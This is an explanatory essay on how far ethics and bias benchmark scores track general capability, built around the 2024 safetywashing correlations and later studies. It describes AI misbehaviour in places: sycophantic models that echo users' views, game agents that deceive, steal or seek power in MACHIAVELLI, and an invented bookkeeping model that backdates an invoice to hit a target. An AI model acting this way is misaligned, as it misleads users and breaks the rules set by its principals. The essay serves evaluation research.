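# Do ethics and bias benchmarks measure general capability, and what does that mean for curating training text?

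## What the benchmarks test, and what targeted curation means

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of their abilities from their training text. Developers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, for example with school mathematics or medical exam questions. A smaller group tests for ethics and social bias, and developers sometimes publish those scores as evidence that a model is safe or fair. They may then be tempted to change the training text until those scores go up.

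Suppose a developer trains a model, then trains it again from scratch on the same corpus plus two billion words of advice columns, court judgments and essays on right and wrong. The first model scores 64% on ETHICS, a large test of moral judgement, and the second scores 70%. The added text may have changed the model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do when several responses are within its ability. But court judgments are also careful, closely argued prose, and training on more such prose may have made the model better at following a story and drawing inferences from it, which would raise its score on a law exam too. The six-point gain fits either explanation, though the developer only wanted to change the model's dispositions.

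The tests differ a lot in what a model has to do to earn a point, and this affects how far a score can settle the question.

### Tests of moral judgement and conduct

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, built ETHICS from more than 130,000 examples, most of which crowdworkers wrote. In the commonsense part, the model reads a short first-person story and labels whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way. For example, it should label a story such as "I told my sister I had posted her job application, though it was still in my bag" as "wrong". In the other parts, the model judges whether a ground for treating someone differently is reasonable (justice), which character trait a person shows (virtue), whether an excuse releases someone from a request (duty), and which of two events is more pleasant (well-being). On justice, duty and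 virtue, a model gets credit only if it answers a whole group of related items correctly, so random guessing earns about 6% on justice, compared with 50% on the commonsense stories.

The items are meant to be easy for people. Hendrycks and colleagues removed scenarios on which their annotators disagreed, and they recruited writers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain, so the score measures agreement with a broad consensus among English speakers in those countries. They describe the dataset as a way to measure ethical knowledge, and they say the task requires a model to connect facts about the physical and social world to value judgements. A model that understands text better should therefore score higher, and their own results fit this expectation. The average score rose from 51.6% for BERT-base, a small language model of the time, to 56.1% for the larger BERT-large, and to 68.0%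 for RoBERTa-large, which has the same architecture as BERT-large but was trained on about ten times as much text. The extra text was general writing, with no special emphasis on morals.

MACHIAVELLI tests how a model acts in 134 text adventure games, which *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes. In each scene the model picks one action from a list. Every action is labelled with the game points it earns and any harm it involves, such as deception, theft, killing or a grab for power. In an invented scene, the player is steward to a dying duke and may forge his will, send for the notary or go home. Forging the will could well win the game. The harm scores add up such choices over a playthrough and compare the total with that of an agent that picks at random, whose score is set at 100, so a lower score is better.

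A middling score here is hard to interpret. Mujtaba and colleagues trained agents purely to collect points in ten of the games. These agents averaged 29.7 points, compared with 12.0 for the random agent, and scored 162 on ethical violations. LLaMA 2 7B, a small language model, scored 104 on violations but earned only 12.8 points, so its lower violations score may reflect restraint or just poor play.

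The sycophancy test is simpler. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of how far safety benchmarks track general ability, describes it as a measure of how often a model repeats the answer the user prefers. In an invented example, the user writes, "I'm a retired teacher and I've campaigned for years for a longer school day. Should the school day be longer?" The model answers yes or no, and earns the point if it picks the answer the user does not favour. A model that would say yes to anyone also loses the point on this item, so only the pattern over many users and questions is informative.

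### Tests of social bias

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, is a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) built it from hand-written templates, each with two forms. The ambiguous form leaves out the fact that would settle the answer: "A 70-year-old and a 25-year-old both started at the bakery on Monday. Who had trouble with the till?" The options are the two people and some version of "cannot be determined", which is correct. The disambiguated form adds the missing fact: "The 25-year-old kept asking how the till worked, while the 70-year-old had used the same one for years." The correct answer is then the 25-year-old. Every item also comes with the opposite question ("Who had no trouble with the till?"), so a researcher can tell whether a model is relying on a stereotype or tends to name the same group whatever the question.

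For ambiguous items, a good result is a high share of "cannot be determined" answers and a bias score near zero, meaning that the remaining answers do not lean towards the stereotype. For disambiguated items, a good result is mostly high accuracy, which mostly reflects reading comprehension because the text states the answer. Bias can still affect accuracy on these items. Parrish and colleagues found models up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the stated fact agreed with the stereotype than when it went against it. The two kinds of item also check each other, since a model that answered "cannot be determined" to everything would have a perfect score on the ambiguous half and zero on the rest.

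Parrish and colleagues warn that a low bias score does not prove a model unbiased, because each category uses only a few templates about American stereotypes. *PakBBQ* (Hashmat, Mirza and Raza, 2025), a later adaptation for Pakistan, provides some support for that warning. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, answered 88% of the directly translated templates correctly in the English version, but only 49% of the new ones about topics such as sect, region and Urdu forms of address. Some of the new items in that version are in Urdu written in Roman letters, so unfamiliar language may explain part of the drop.

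CrowS-Pairs consists of 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the words naming a group, for example "The old man couldn't work his new phone" and "The young man couldn't work his new phone". The researcher computes the probability the model assigns to each sentence and counts how often the more stereotyping one is more probable. A model with no preference would favour the stereotyping sentence about half the time. In *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia and colleagues (2020) found that all three models they tested favoured the stereotyping sentences in every category. The test requires no skill at answering questions, which is attractive if one wants to keep competence out of the score. However, *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey of such tests, points out that the sentences are limited because they are short and stand alone. A worse problem is that noise in the pairs may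 make them a poor indicator of bias, as the dataset's creators concede on its repository page, citing later work by Blodgett and colleagues.

Winogender, which Rachel Rudinger and colleagues published in 2018, tests whether a model can tell who a pronoun refers to. In an invented example, "The mechanic phoned the customer because she had finished the repair", "she" is the mechanic, who did the repair, but a model that associates mechanics with men may pick the customer. Other versions of the sentence use "he" or "they". To score well, a model must identify the right person whatever the pronoun, which also takes a fair amount of plain comprehension. Ren and colleagues note that Winogender's creators acknowledged that the test cannot prove an absence of bias.

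In Discrim-Eval, the model reads a case, such as a 30-year-old Black woman with a steady income who wants a loan to open a shop, and decides whether the bank should approve the loan. The researcher then changes only the age, gender or race and checks whether "yes" becomes more or less likely. A model scores best if its answer doesn't change, even if the answer isn't sensible, so a model that rejected everyone would look perfectly fair.

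### Moral knowledge and disposition

Moral knowledge is the ability to recognise what people judge right or wrong, and labelled questions like those in ETHICS test it. A disposition, which many papers call a "propensity", shows only in what a model does when it could have done something else. A model can have moral knowledge without the disposition to act on it. Suppose a company uses a model for its bookkeeping. An accountant asks it whether it is wrong to backdate an invoice so that a sale falls in the previous quarter, and the model says it is and gives good reasons. The next day it is told to meet the quarter's sales target, the books are one sale short, and it backdates an invoice. ETHICS would test only the kind of answer the model gave the accountant, so it would miss the backdating.

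That case is invented, but Mujtaba and colleagues built a system in which one can see the gap directly. They trained one set of models to recognise harmful actions in the MACHIAVELLI games, with an average accuracy of 88.8%, and a separate agent to choose actions for points. A weight α between 0 and 1 then mixes the two, so that the probability of an action a is

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_detector(a).

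With α at 0, the detector had no effect on the agent's choices, and the agent's score for killing was 162, well above the random agent's 100. With α at 1, the detector for killing alone determined the choices. The score fell to 50, and points fell to about the random agent's level. The detector was equally good at recognising a killing at both settings; only the weight given to its output changed. An ordinary language model has no such setting. Whatever it has learned about right and wrong is stored in the same network that produces its actions, so text that teaches it about right and wrong could also change how it acts, though how often this happens has to be measured.

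Ren and colleagues make the same distinction between knowledge and propensity. After finding that ETHICS scores rise steeply with general capability while sycophancy gets worse, they place ETHICS under knowledge, and MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy under propensity. But they warn, rightly it seems, against assuming that a test is independent of capability just because it concerns behaviour. The names of bias tests aren't a reliable guide to what they measure either. Disambiguated BBQ and Winogender rely on comprehension, while ambiguous BBQ, CrowS-Pairs and Discrim-Eval are closer to tests of what a model does by default.

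### General capability and the stages of training

A model that is good at school mathematics is usually also good at medical questions and at puzzles about everyday objects. General capability is what a model's scores on many such tests have in common, and researchers usually summarise it as one number per model. Ren and colleagues found that a single component accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models across twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. A long story in the ETHICS benchmark can run to six paragraphs with several morally relevant details, so the abilities that help a model with a medical case history may help there too.

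Models acquire their abilities and habits over several stages of training. The first, pretraining, uses by far the most text and teaches the model to predict the next word across a huge mix of web pages, books and code. Midtraining is shorter and continues next-word prediction on selected text, often with more mathematics, code or high-quality prose. Post-training then turns the resulting "base model" into an assistant, using examples of instructions and good replies, and feedback on which replies people prefer.

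The training stage matters when changing a model through its text. Two billion words make up 0.02% of a pretraining corpus of ten trillion words, but 2% of a midtraining corpus of a hundred billion. Post-training can also hide or undo the effects of earlier stages, so a result for a base model may not hold for the assistant that people use. Ren and colleagues analysed base and chat models separately.

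### Forms of targeted curation and their possible results

Targeted curation means changing the training text to change one chosen disposition or ability. Suppose a developer wants a model that flatters less. The developer can filter out forum threads and sales copy that tell people what they want to hear, or keep those documents and have another model rewrite them so that the reply in each thread disagrees politely where the original gave in. The developer can also add text, either new dialogues that show honest disagreement or extra copies of suitable documents already in the corpus (upsampling). Hendrycks and colleagues had something like addition in mind in 2020. They considered their own dataset too small to "load" ethical knowledge into a model, and expected benefits once pretraining supplied more of that knowledge.

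All of these methods affect more than their target. A filter that removes flattery will also remove useful facts from the same threads. Rewriting tends to improve grammar and argument as well as change the attitude, and new dialogues give the model extra practice in following a conversation. So a curation can unintentionally raise or lower general competence. If it only raised competence, the model should improve on ETHICS, disambiguated BBQ and Winogender, and also on mathematics and medical questions, but still flatter users as much as before.

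The developer hopes for a narrower effect. The model would flatter less, even in conversations unlike any in the new text, without changes to its knowledge and reasoning scores or to dispositions unrelated to the text.

The text might also change the model's character more broadly. A model trained on thousands of frank replies might become blunt with people in distress, refuse more requests, or admit its own mistakes more readily. Unintended effects like these are called spillover, whether they are welcome or not. A test of flattery alone would not detect them, so evaluators could easily mistake a broad change of character for a precise one.

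A single corpus can have all of these effects at once. Of the six points the developer gained on ETHICS, four might come from better reading and two from a change in what the model treats as acceptable. The score alone doesn't show how the gain divides, because both changes produce the same correct labels.

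## The correlation test across models and its 2024 results

Comparing many existing models is one way to estimate how much of a benchmark score reflects general competence. If the models that do best at mathematics and medicine nearly always do best on ETHICS too, a model's ETHICS score adds little information beyond its mathematics and medicine scores. In 2024, Ren and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation and applied it to dozens of safety benchmarks to expose "safetywashing", their word for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

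### From a table of scores to one correlation

The calculation starts from a table with one row per model and one column per capability benchmark. To show the steps, this example uses six invented models and three invented capability tests. The last two columns hold invented safety scores: the share of moral labels a model gets right, and the share of answers in which it does not simply repeat the user's opinion.

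| Invented model | Maths (%) | Medicine (%) | Everyday reasoning (%) | Capabilities score | Moral labels (%) | Not flattering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 20 | 30 | 58 | −2.2 | 51 | 41 |
| Birch | 30 | 42 | 52 | −1.5 | 55 | 33 |
| Cedar | 40 | 36 | 64 | −0.8 | 63 | 44 |
| Elm | 50 | 48 | 70 | 0.5 | 60 | 36 |
| Fir | 60 | 54 | 82 | 1.8 | 74 | 22 |
| Hazel | 70 | 60 | 76 | 2.2 | 71 | 27 |

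The maths scores are more spread out than the others and would dominate a simple sum, so the researcher first standardises each capability column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The maths column has a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 17.1, so Ash's 20% becomes (20 − 45) / 17.1 = −1.46.

Next comes principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of the standardised columns along which the models differ most. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always win.) In this table the weights come out at 0.60 for maths, 0.57 for medicine and 0.56 for everyday reasoning. They are nearly equal because the three tests rank the models in almost the same order. This weighted sum is the first principal component, and it accounts for 91% of the variation in the three columns. A model's position on it is its capabilities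 score. For Ash that is

0.60 × (−1.46) + 0.57 × (−1.46) + 0.56 × (−0.88) ≈ −2.2.

With B for the standardised table and PC₁ for the list of weights, the general formula is

capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

A score of zero is the average of the models in the table, so adding or dropping a model shifts every score. Scores are therefore comparable only within one analysis.

The last step compares the capabilities score with a safety score by Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models. With n models and no ties,

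ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On moral labels, Cedar and Elm have swapped places relative to their capability ranks, and so have Fir and Hazel. Four models are therefore one rank out, Σd² is 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. On flattery Σd² is 58 and ρ is −0.66, so the more capable invented models flatter more. Ren and colleagues call this number the capabilities correlation and print it as a percentage, 89% or −66%, though it isn't a share of anything.

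The correlation uses only ranks, so it doesn't reflect the size of a gain. If Hazel's moral score rose from 71 to 73, ρ would stay at 0.89. A test on which all six models scored between 60% and 61% could still show a perfect correlation. Ren and colleagues therefore also look at the slope, which is how far the safety score moves as capability rises.

They then repeat the comparison with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, in place of the capabilities score. When a model's compute isn't published, they estimate it as 6 × parameters × training tokens (tokens are the word pieces a model reads). For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, that is about 8.4 × 10²² operations. Using compute avoids having to choose capability tests, but it is hardly an independent check, because compute and the capabilities score have a rank correlation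 of 96.5% among base models.

### The 2024 sample and its yardsticks

Ren and colleagues ran the analysis separately on 26 chat models and 27 base models, all with downloadable weights, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Falcon, Gemma, Yi, DeepSeek and DBRX families of 2023 and early 2024. The capability score combined twelve benchmarks, including school and competition mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), medical exam questions (MedQA), a broad exam in dozens of subjects (MMLU), and several tests of everyday reasoning such as HellaSwag and Winogrande. The first component accounted for more of the variation among base models (78.3%) than among chat models (70.8%). Chat model scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Compute figures were available for 21 of the 26 chat models.

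Ren and colleagues give two comparisons for judging what counts as a high correlation. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Pairs of capability benchmarks correlate at 67.5% on average across the chat models, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. A safety benchmark whose correlation with capability is in that range is therefore about as closely related to capability as capability benchmarks are to each other. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low.

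The 67.5% figure comes from correlating individual tests with each other, whereas each safety benchmark is correlated with a composite of twelve tests, which averages out much of the noise in individual tests. A fairer comparison is the correlation between each of the twelve tests and the composite. Among chat models, this is between 80% and 90% for eleven of the tests and 61.5% for MATH. These correlations are slightly inflated because each test is part of the composite.

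### Results for the ethics and bias benchmarks

Ren and colleagues reversed scores where necessary so that higher always means safer. A positive correlation therefore means that more capable models score as safer. The table gives the correlations in per cent. Its last column comes from the paper's appendix, and a dash marks a compute correlation the paper does not report.

| Benchmark | Chat models: capability | Chat models: compute | Base models: capability |
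|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 82.2 | 81.6 | 70.3 |
| MACHIAVELLI | −49.9 | −31.6 | −48.3 |
| Sycophancy | −66.8 | −66.8 | −65.6 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | −37.3 | −17.5 | 30.8 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | 76.8 | – | 83.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 28.5 | 2.8 | −31.6 |
| Discrim-Eval | 33.2 | 34.2 | 14.1 |
| Winogender | 75.6 | – | 85.9 |

ETHICS correlates with the capabilities score about as closely as MMLU does (83.2%), even though MMLU is one of the twelve tests that make up that score. ETHICS scores also rise steeply as the capabilities score rises. Ranking these models by ETHICS would have given much the same order as ranking them by MMLU.

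Ren and colleagues conclude that the bias benchmarks they evaluated are generally not prone to safetywashing. All three benchmarks in the paper's main bias table (ambiguous BBQ, CrowS-Pairs and Discrim-Eval) have correlations with general capability below the 40% line. The paper is often summarised as showing that ethics and bias benchmarks are capability tests under another name, which is mostly wrong for bias. The two exceptions, disambiguated BBQ and Winogender, depend heavily on comprehension, and even there the paper mainly criticises how the tests are used. The BBQ paper presented the disambiguated items as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, yet Google DeepMind reported accuracy on them as a safety result for its Gemma models.

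Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. A noisy test correlates weakly with everything, and CrowS-Pairs has known problems of that kind. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data and found that many of the benchmarks with low or negative correlations barely agree with one another. The clear exception was three tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts built to trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. So no single "fairness" or "good conduct" ranking of the 2024 models appears once capability is set aside.

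Discrim-Eval's overall correlation of 33.2% is based on each model's largest gap between groups, which obscures differences between the comparisons. Among chat models, the race and gender comparisons correlate positively with capability, from 13.6% to 34.2%, while the two age comparisons correlate negatively, at −43.2% and −30.2%. More capable chat models tended to treat women and men slightly more alike, and people of different ages less alike.

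The paper's discussion counts the negative correlations for MACHIAVELLI (−49.9%) and sycophancy (−66.8%) as "low" because the paper focuses on benchmarks that a developer can improve simply by scaling up. But a correlation of −66.8% is as far from independence as one of 66.8%. Sycophancy was strongly correlated with capability in these models, and more capable models tended to flatter more. The figure for base models is almost the same, so the pattern was there before post-training. The MACHIAVELLI correlation is weaker evidence of a link to capability because it ranks models whose scores differed little.

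### Knowledge and disposition in the figures

Ren and colleagues warn against relying on the split between moral knowledge and propensity without measuring, and their paper's appendix supports the warning. All five parts of ETHICS, the paper's main example of a knowledge benchmark, test knowledge, yet their capabilities correlations among chat models range from 75.0% for well-being and 73.5% for virtue down to 50.9% for justice and 38.8% for duty. By the paper's own rule, the correlation for duty is low.

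The full ETHICS benchmark correlates with capability more strongly than any of its five parts, probably because averaging five noisy scores removes some of the noise. A developer who reports only the duty items and finds them nearly unrelated to capability may therefore have picked a noisier measure.

Other moral tests also gave mixed results. SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, had a 71.7% correlation with general capability for chat models, as one would expect. MoralChoice, which asks a model to choose between two courses of action, had a correlation of 46.7%, but most models scored close to 100% on the test, so their ranking means little.

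### What changes with the scoring rule and the sample

The same answers can have a high or low capabilities correlation depending on the scoring method. The clearest example in Ren and colleagues' paper is calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the actual outcomes. Across chat models, it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU. Root-mean-square calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and compares each group's confidence with its share of correct answers, had a correlation of only 20.1%.

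The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration because it adds a second term to the squared calibration error. If p is the chance of being right at a given level of confidence, this term is the average of p(1 − p). For a perfectly calibrated model, it is 0.24 if the model is right 60% of the time and about 0.05 if the model is right 95% of the time. The more accurate model therefore gets a better score, even though both are equally well calibrated. An ethics or bias score can also contain a term like this, which you can't tell from the benchmark's name.

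*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing with R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads a record of an AI agent's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. Across 20 models from 2024 and 2025, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the unsafe and harmless records, had a rank correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. The correlation between MMLU and specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly labels harmless, was 0.16, though it had been 0.85 on the first nine models tested. Specificity on R-Judge also had a correlation of −0.64 with safety on a benchmark of harmful tasks among seven models, suggesting a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 among eighteen.

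The 2024 paper had more models than that, but its low correlations are still imprecise. For 26 independent models, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly −67% to 3% for ambiguous BBQ and −13% to 61% for CrowS-Pairs, compared with 63% to 92% for ETHICS. The models are also not independent, since eight of the 26 are different sizes of one family, Qwen1.5. The ETHICS correlation is high enough to remain convincing despite this uncertainty, but the exact values for the bias tests are unreliable, and even their signs are in doubt.

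The base-model results add to that doubt. Ren and colleagues write that their analysis generally does not change much when they use base models, and this holds for ETHICS and sycophancy. But ambiguous BBQ's correlation with capability is −37.3% among chat models and 30.8% among base models, and CrowS-Pairs goes from 28.5% to −31.6%. All four correlations are below 40% in magnitude, so both benchmarks count as "not strongly correlated" in either group. Still, a developer who wants to know whether bigger models lean more on stereotypes would get opposite answers from chat and base models. MACHIAVELLI's violations score also differs between the groups. It is nearly unrelated to capability among base models, at 8.3%, but its correlation is about −53% among chat models.

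Post-training also changes how models rank on the capabilities score. Among base models, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 scores 2.14 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scores 0.43. Among chat models the order reverses, with Qwen1.5 at 0.76 and Llama 3 at 1.10. Ren and colleagues computed the two sets of scores separately, so only the order within each set is comparable. A safety score that looks unrelated to capability among chat models may partly reflect how well each developer handled post-training.

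### Newer models

These figures are now dated, since the strongest models in the sample are from the first half of 2024. The main analysis left out closed models, partly because they did not provide the probabilities that several tests need. When Ren and colleagues recomputed the scores with GPT-4o included, that model, then OpenAI's leading one, scored clearly higher than every open model.

No one seems to have repeated this calculation for ETHICS and BBQ on the models of 2025 and 2026. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) came closest in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 chat models, from Llama 2 up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-flash, on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 that ranked the models reliably. They computed the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks instead of building a capabilities score, then tested whether benchmarks meant to measure the same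 thing correlate more with each other than with the rest.

The model rankings from ETHICS and MoralChoice, the two ethics benchmarks, agreed more with the rankings from capability benchmarks than with each other. Desai and colleagues checked this on individual questions, using a statistical model that gives each language model an ability number and each question a difficulty. They fitted it to pairs of benchmarks twice, once with a single ability number per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate number for each, and compared how well the two versions predicted answers they had held back. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate numbers improved the prediction by only 0.012 for pairs of one ethics and one capability benchmark, the same as for two capability benchmarks. For comparison, separate numbers improved it by 0.062 when they paired tests of refusing harmful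 requests with tests of not refusing harmless ones.

BBQ accuracy, averaged over ambiguous and disambiguated items, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). That fits the 2024 result for the disambiguated half, and it matters more now because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. Correlations among the bias benchmarks were generally weak, and many were near or below zero. Desai and colleagues also split their models at October 2024 and found the same overall patterns in the 27 older and 26 newer ones, so the close correlation between ethics and capability tests does not seem limited to the models of 2023.

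In their data, benchmarks with the same answer format, such as multiple choice or free text graded by another model, tended to rank models alike. In a joint analysis, sharing a format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a topic (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). ETHICS and most capability tests require a short fixed answer that a program can check, so some of their agreement may also come from how well models handle that kind of test, though the item-level result suggests that format isn't the only cause.

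Desai and colleagues put sycophancy in a group called unsafe behaviour, whose average score still gets worse with capability in newer models. But the group also contains a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, where a more knowledgeable model scores as less safe by definition, so we can't tell from the average whether more capable models are still more sycophantic.

*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are to take unsafe actions in agent tasks, in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation. It reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and rank on LMArena, a public ranking built from people's votes between pairs of anonymous models. LMArena rank is a loose measure of capability (in Ren and colleagues' data it correlated at 62.1% with the capabilities score), which would weaken any correlation. Still, the result doesn't suggest that newer models came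 to act more safely just because people preferred them.

### How much one number leaves out

All of these comparisons assume that a single number can represent general capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested this assumption on newer benchmarks and models. Among benchmarks with at least five models in common, it found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. So doing well on a mathematics test predicts doing well on a coding test almost as reliably as it predicts doing well on another mathematics test.

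Part of that agreement comes from comparing very unequal models. Epoch AI notes that when a benchmark covers models from 2019 to 2025, nearly any other test will rank them the same way, because the old ones fail at everything. Rankings can differ more when a benchmark covers only one year's models. The models in Ren and colleagues' sample also vary widely in size, from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion. The ETHICS correlation among, say, the ten strongest chat models might be much lower than 82.2%.

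Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Google's Gemini 3, reports that the first principal component of a large table of benchmark scores explains about half the variance. Ren and colleagues found 70.8% for chat models, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because Epoch AI used harder and more varied tests, including long agent tasks, and had to estimate many missing scores from similar models. The component still looks like general capability because its weights on the benchmarks are all positive and close in size.

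A second component is barely distinguishable from noise. It is high for models that do well at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, but poorly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the post's title refers to "Claudiness", and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. According to the post, this suggests that developers' priorities also affect the scores. Adjusting a safety score for a single capabilities number would not remove that effect, so researchers could mistake a developer's focus on agent tasks for a difference in disposition.

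The post also sets out two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve all of them at once. Benchmark tables look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent explanation, and the heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence. Under that explanation, the ETHICS score would have risen alongside MMLU in 2024 partly because larger training runs also took in more text about how people treat one another. The correlation of 82.2% would look the same under either explanation.

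## Later studies of moral judgement across models

Most of the moral tests in the 2024 analysis scored whether a model picked the expected label. Studies from 2025 and 2026 instead scored how closely a model's choices match those of millions of people, how well it argues about a dilemma, and what it does when a forbidden shortcut would finish its task. Some of these studies found a clear link between scores and model size, and others found almost none.

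### Agreement with human choices

The Moral Machine is an experiment in which people decide who should survive when a self-driving car can't avoid a collision. In an invented example, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men who are crossing legally, or swerve and kill a girl who ran out against the lights. Researchers have used its 40 million decisions, from participants in 233 countries, to estimate how strongly each feature of a case affects people's choices, without marking any answer right or wrong.

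In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave such dilemmas to 75 configurations of language models, with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. Some configurations are successive versions of one model, or the same model with and without extended reasoning, where the model writes out its thinking before answering. The standard models each judged 10,000 generated dilemmas, and the slower reasoning models each judged 5,000.

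The dilemmas vary nine factors. Seven describe the potential victims: their age, gender, social status, fitness, species (human or pet) and number, and whether they are crossing legally. The other two are whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car must swerve to spare them. For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much it changes the probability that the model spares someone, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. If a model spares a group 70% of the time when the group is young and 30% when it is elderly, the value for age is 0.40. A value of 0 means that the factor makes no difference, and a negative value would mean that the model favours the elderly. The nine values form the model's preference vector m, and the Moral Machine data give a matching human vector h. The score is the distance between the two:

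D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²].

Larger models came closer to the human average. The rank correlation between size and distance was −0.73, and the best-fitting curve was D ∝ S^(−0.10), where D is the distance and S is the number of parameters. On this curve, a tenfold increase in size cuts the distance by about 21%, and halving it takes roughly a thousandfold increase. Size accounts for half of the variation in distance on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.50). Even after allowing for model family, a typical model's distance differs from the curve by about a quarter, about as much as a tenfold change in size would produce. A plain logarithmic curve fits nearly as well (R² = 0.47), so the downward trend is better established than the exact formula.

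Release date explained nothing more once the analysis included model size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to show. Extended reasoning helped, and it helped small models most. By Takemoto's fitted coefficients, it shortens the distance by about 30% for a model with one billion parameters, 20% at ten billion and 9% at a hundred billion.

A model can score close to human values without showing good judgement. Fitness and social status are among the nine factors, so if people on average favour fit pedestrians over large ones, a model that treats them alike scores as further away. Takemoto also notes that the participants were mostly from Western countries.

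### Random answering as a partial explanation

Distance can shrink without any change in a model's values. Suppose a model has exactly the human preferences, but in a share q of the dilemmas it loses track of who is where and picks at random. Random picks favour nobody, so each of its nine values shrinks by the factor 1 − q. Then m = (1 − q)h, and

D = q‖h‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of the human vector. The distance is simply proportional to the share of random answers. If a small model guesses in 50% of dilemmas and one ten times its size guesses in 40%, the distance falls by 20%, almost exactly what Takemoto found, even though the two models have identical values.

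Two of Takemoto's other results fit this explanation. Small models differ more from one another than large ones do. They also gain most from extended reasoning, as one would expect if writing out the case helps them keep track of it. Takemoto does not settle whether large models converge on a shared moral profile or mainly become more consistent.

Guessing is probably not the whole explanation. A model that always guessed would have a vector of zeros and a distance of ‖h‖ from people, so guessing alone can't produce a larger distance. Takemoto's coefficients put a typical one-billion-parameter model at about 1.4. For ‖h‖ to be that large, the nine human values would have to be around 0.46 each, which seems too high for a list that includes gender and the choice between swerving and staying on course. The smallest models therefore probably also have odd tendencies, such as nearly always staying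 on course, that larger models lack.

The angle between a model's vector and the human one would be more informative than the distance, because random answers shorten a model's vector without changing its direction. The angle should narrow as models grow if their priorities become more human, and stay the same if they merely guess less. Takemoto has published the nine values for every model, so the angles can be calculated without new data, but the paper reports only distances. Without the angles, a shorter distance after a change of training text could just mean that the model now reads the dilemmas more reliably.

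### The quality of a moral argument

In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) scored models' arguments instead of their choices. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to push on for medical research when a climber shows early signs of altitude sickness. A response earns credit for weighing the research against a colleague's well-being (weight +3) and for noting that the sick climber is the strongest on the team (+2), and it loses credit for recommending that the team leave the climber behind (−3). A response that meets every desirable criterion and no undesirable one scores 100, and the reverse scores 0. A language model judges whether a response meets each criterion.

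Chiu and colleagues tested fourteen reasoning models on the 500 public dilemmas and correlated the scores of the models' final answers with four general measures: Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, competition mathematics, and programming. The correlations ranged from −0.115 to 0.429 for final answers and from −0.245 to 0.216 for thinking traces, the notes the models write before answering. Chiu and colleagues conclude that general benchmarks largely fail to predict moral reasoning.

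The data don't support so strong a conclusion. With 14 models, even the highest correlation, 0.429, is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.78. Half of the correlations use a length-corrected score, MoReBench-Hard, which is the ordinary score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the response's length in characters. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest ordinary score for its final answers (63.4) but wrote the shortest ones, so it ranks first on the corrected score with 30.6. Qwen3-235B, which had the highest ordinary score (77.6), drops to ninth with 12.9. Ranking the 14 models by brevity alone gives almost the same order as the corrected score (rank correlation 0.99), so the corrected correlations mostly show whether capable models write short answers.

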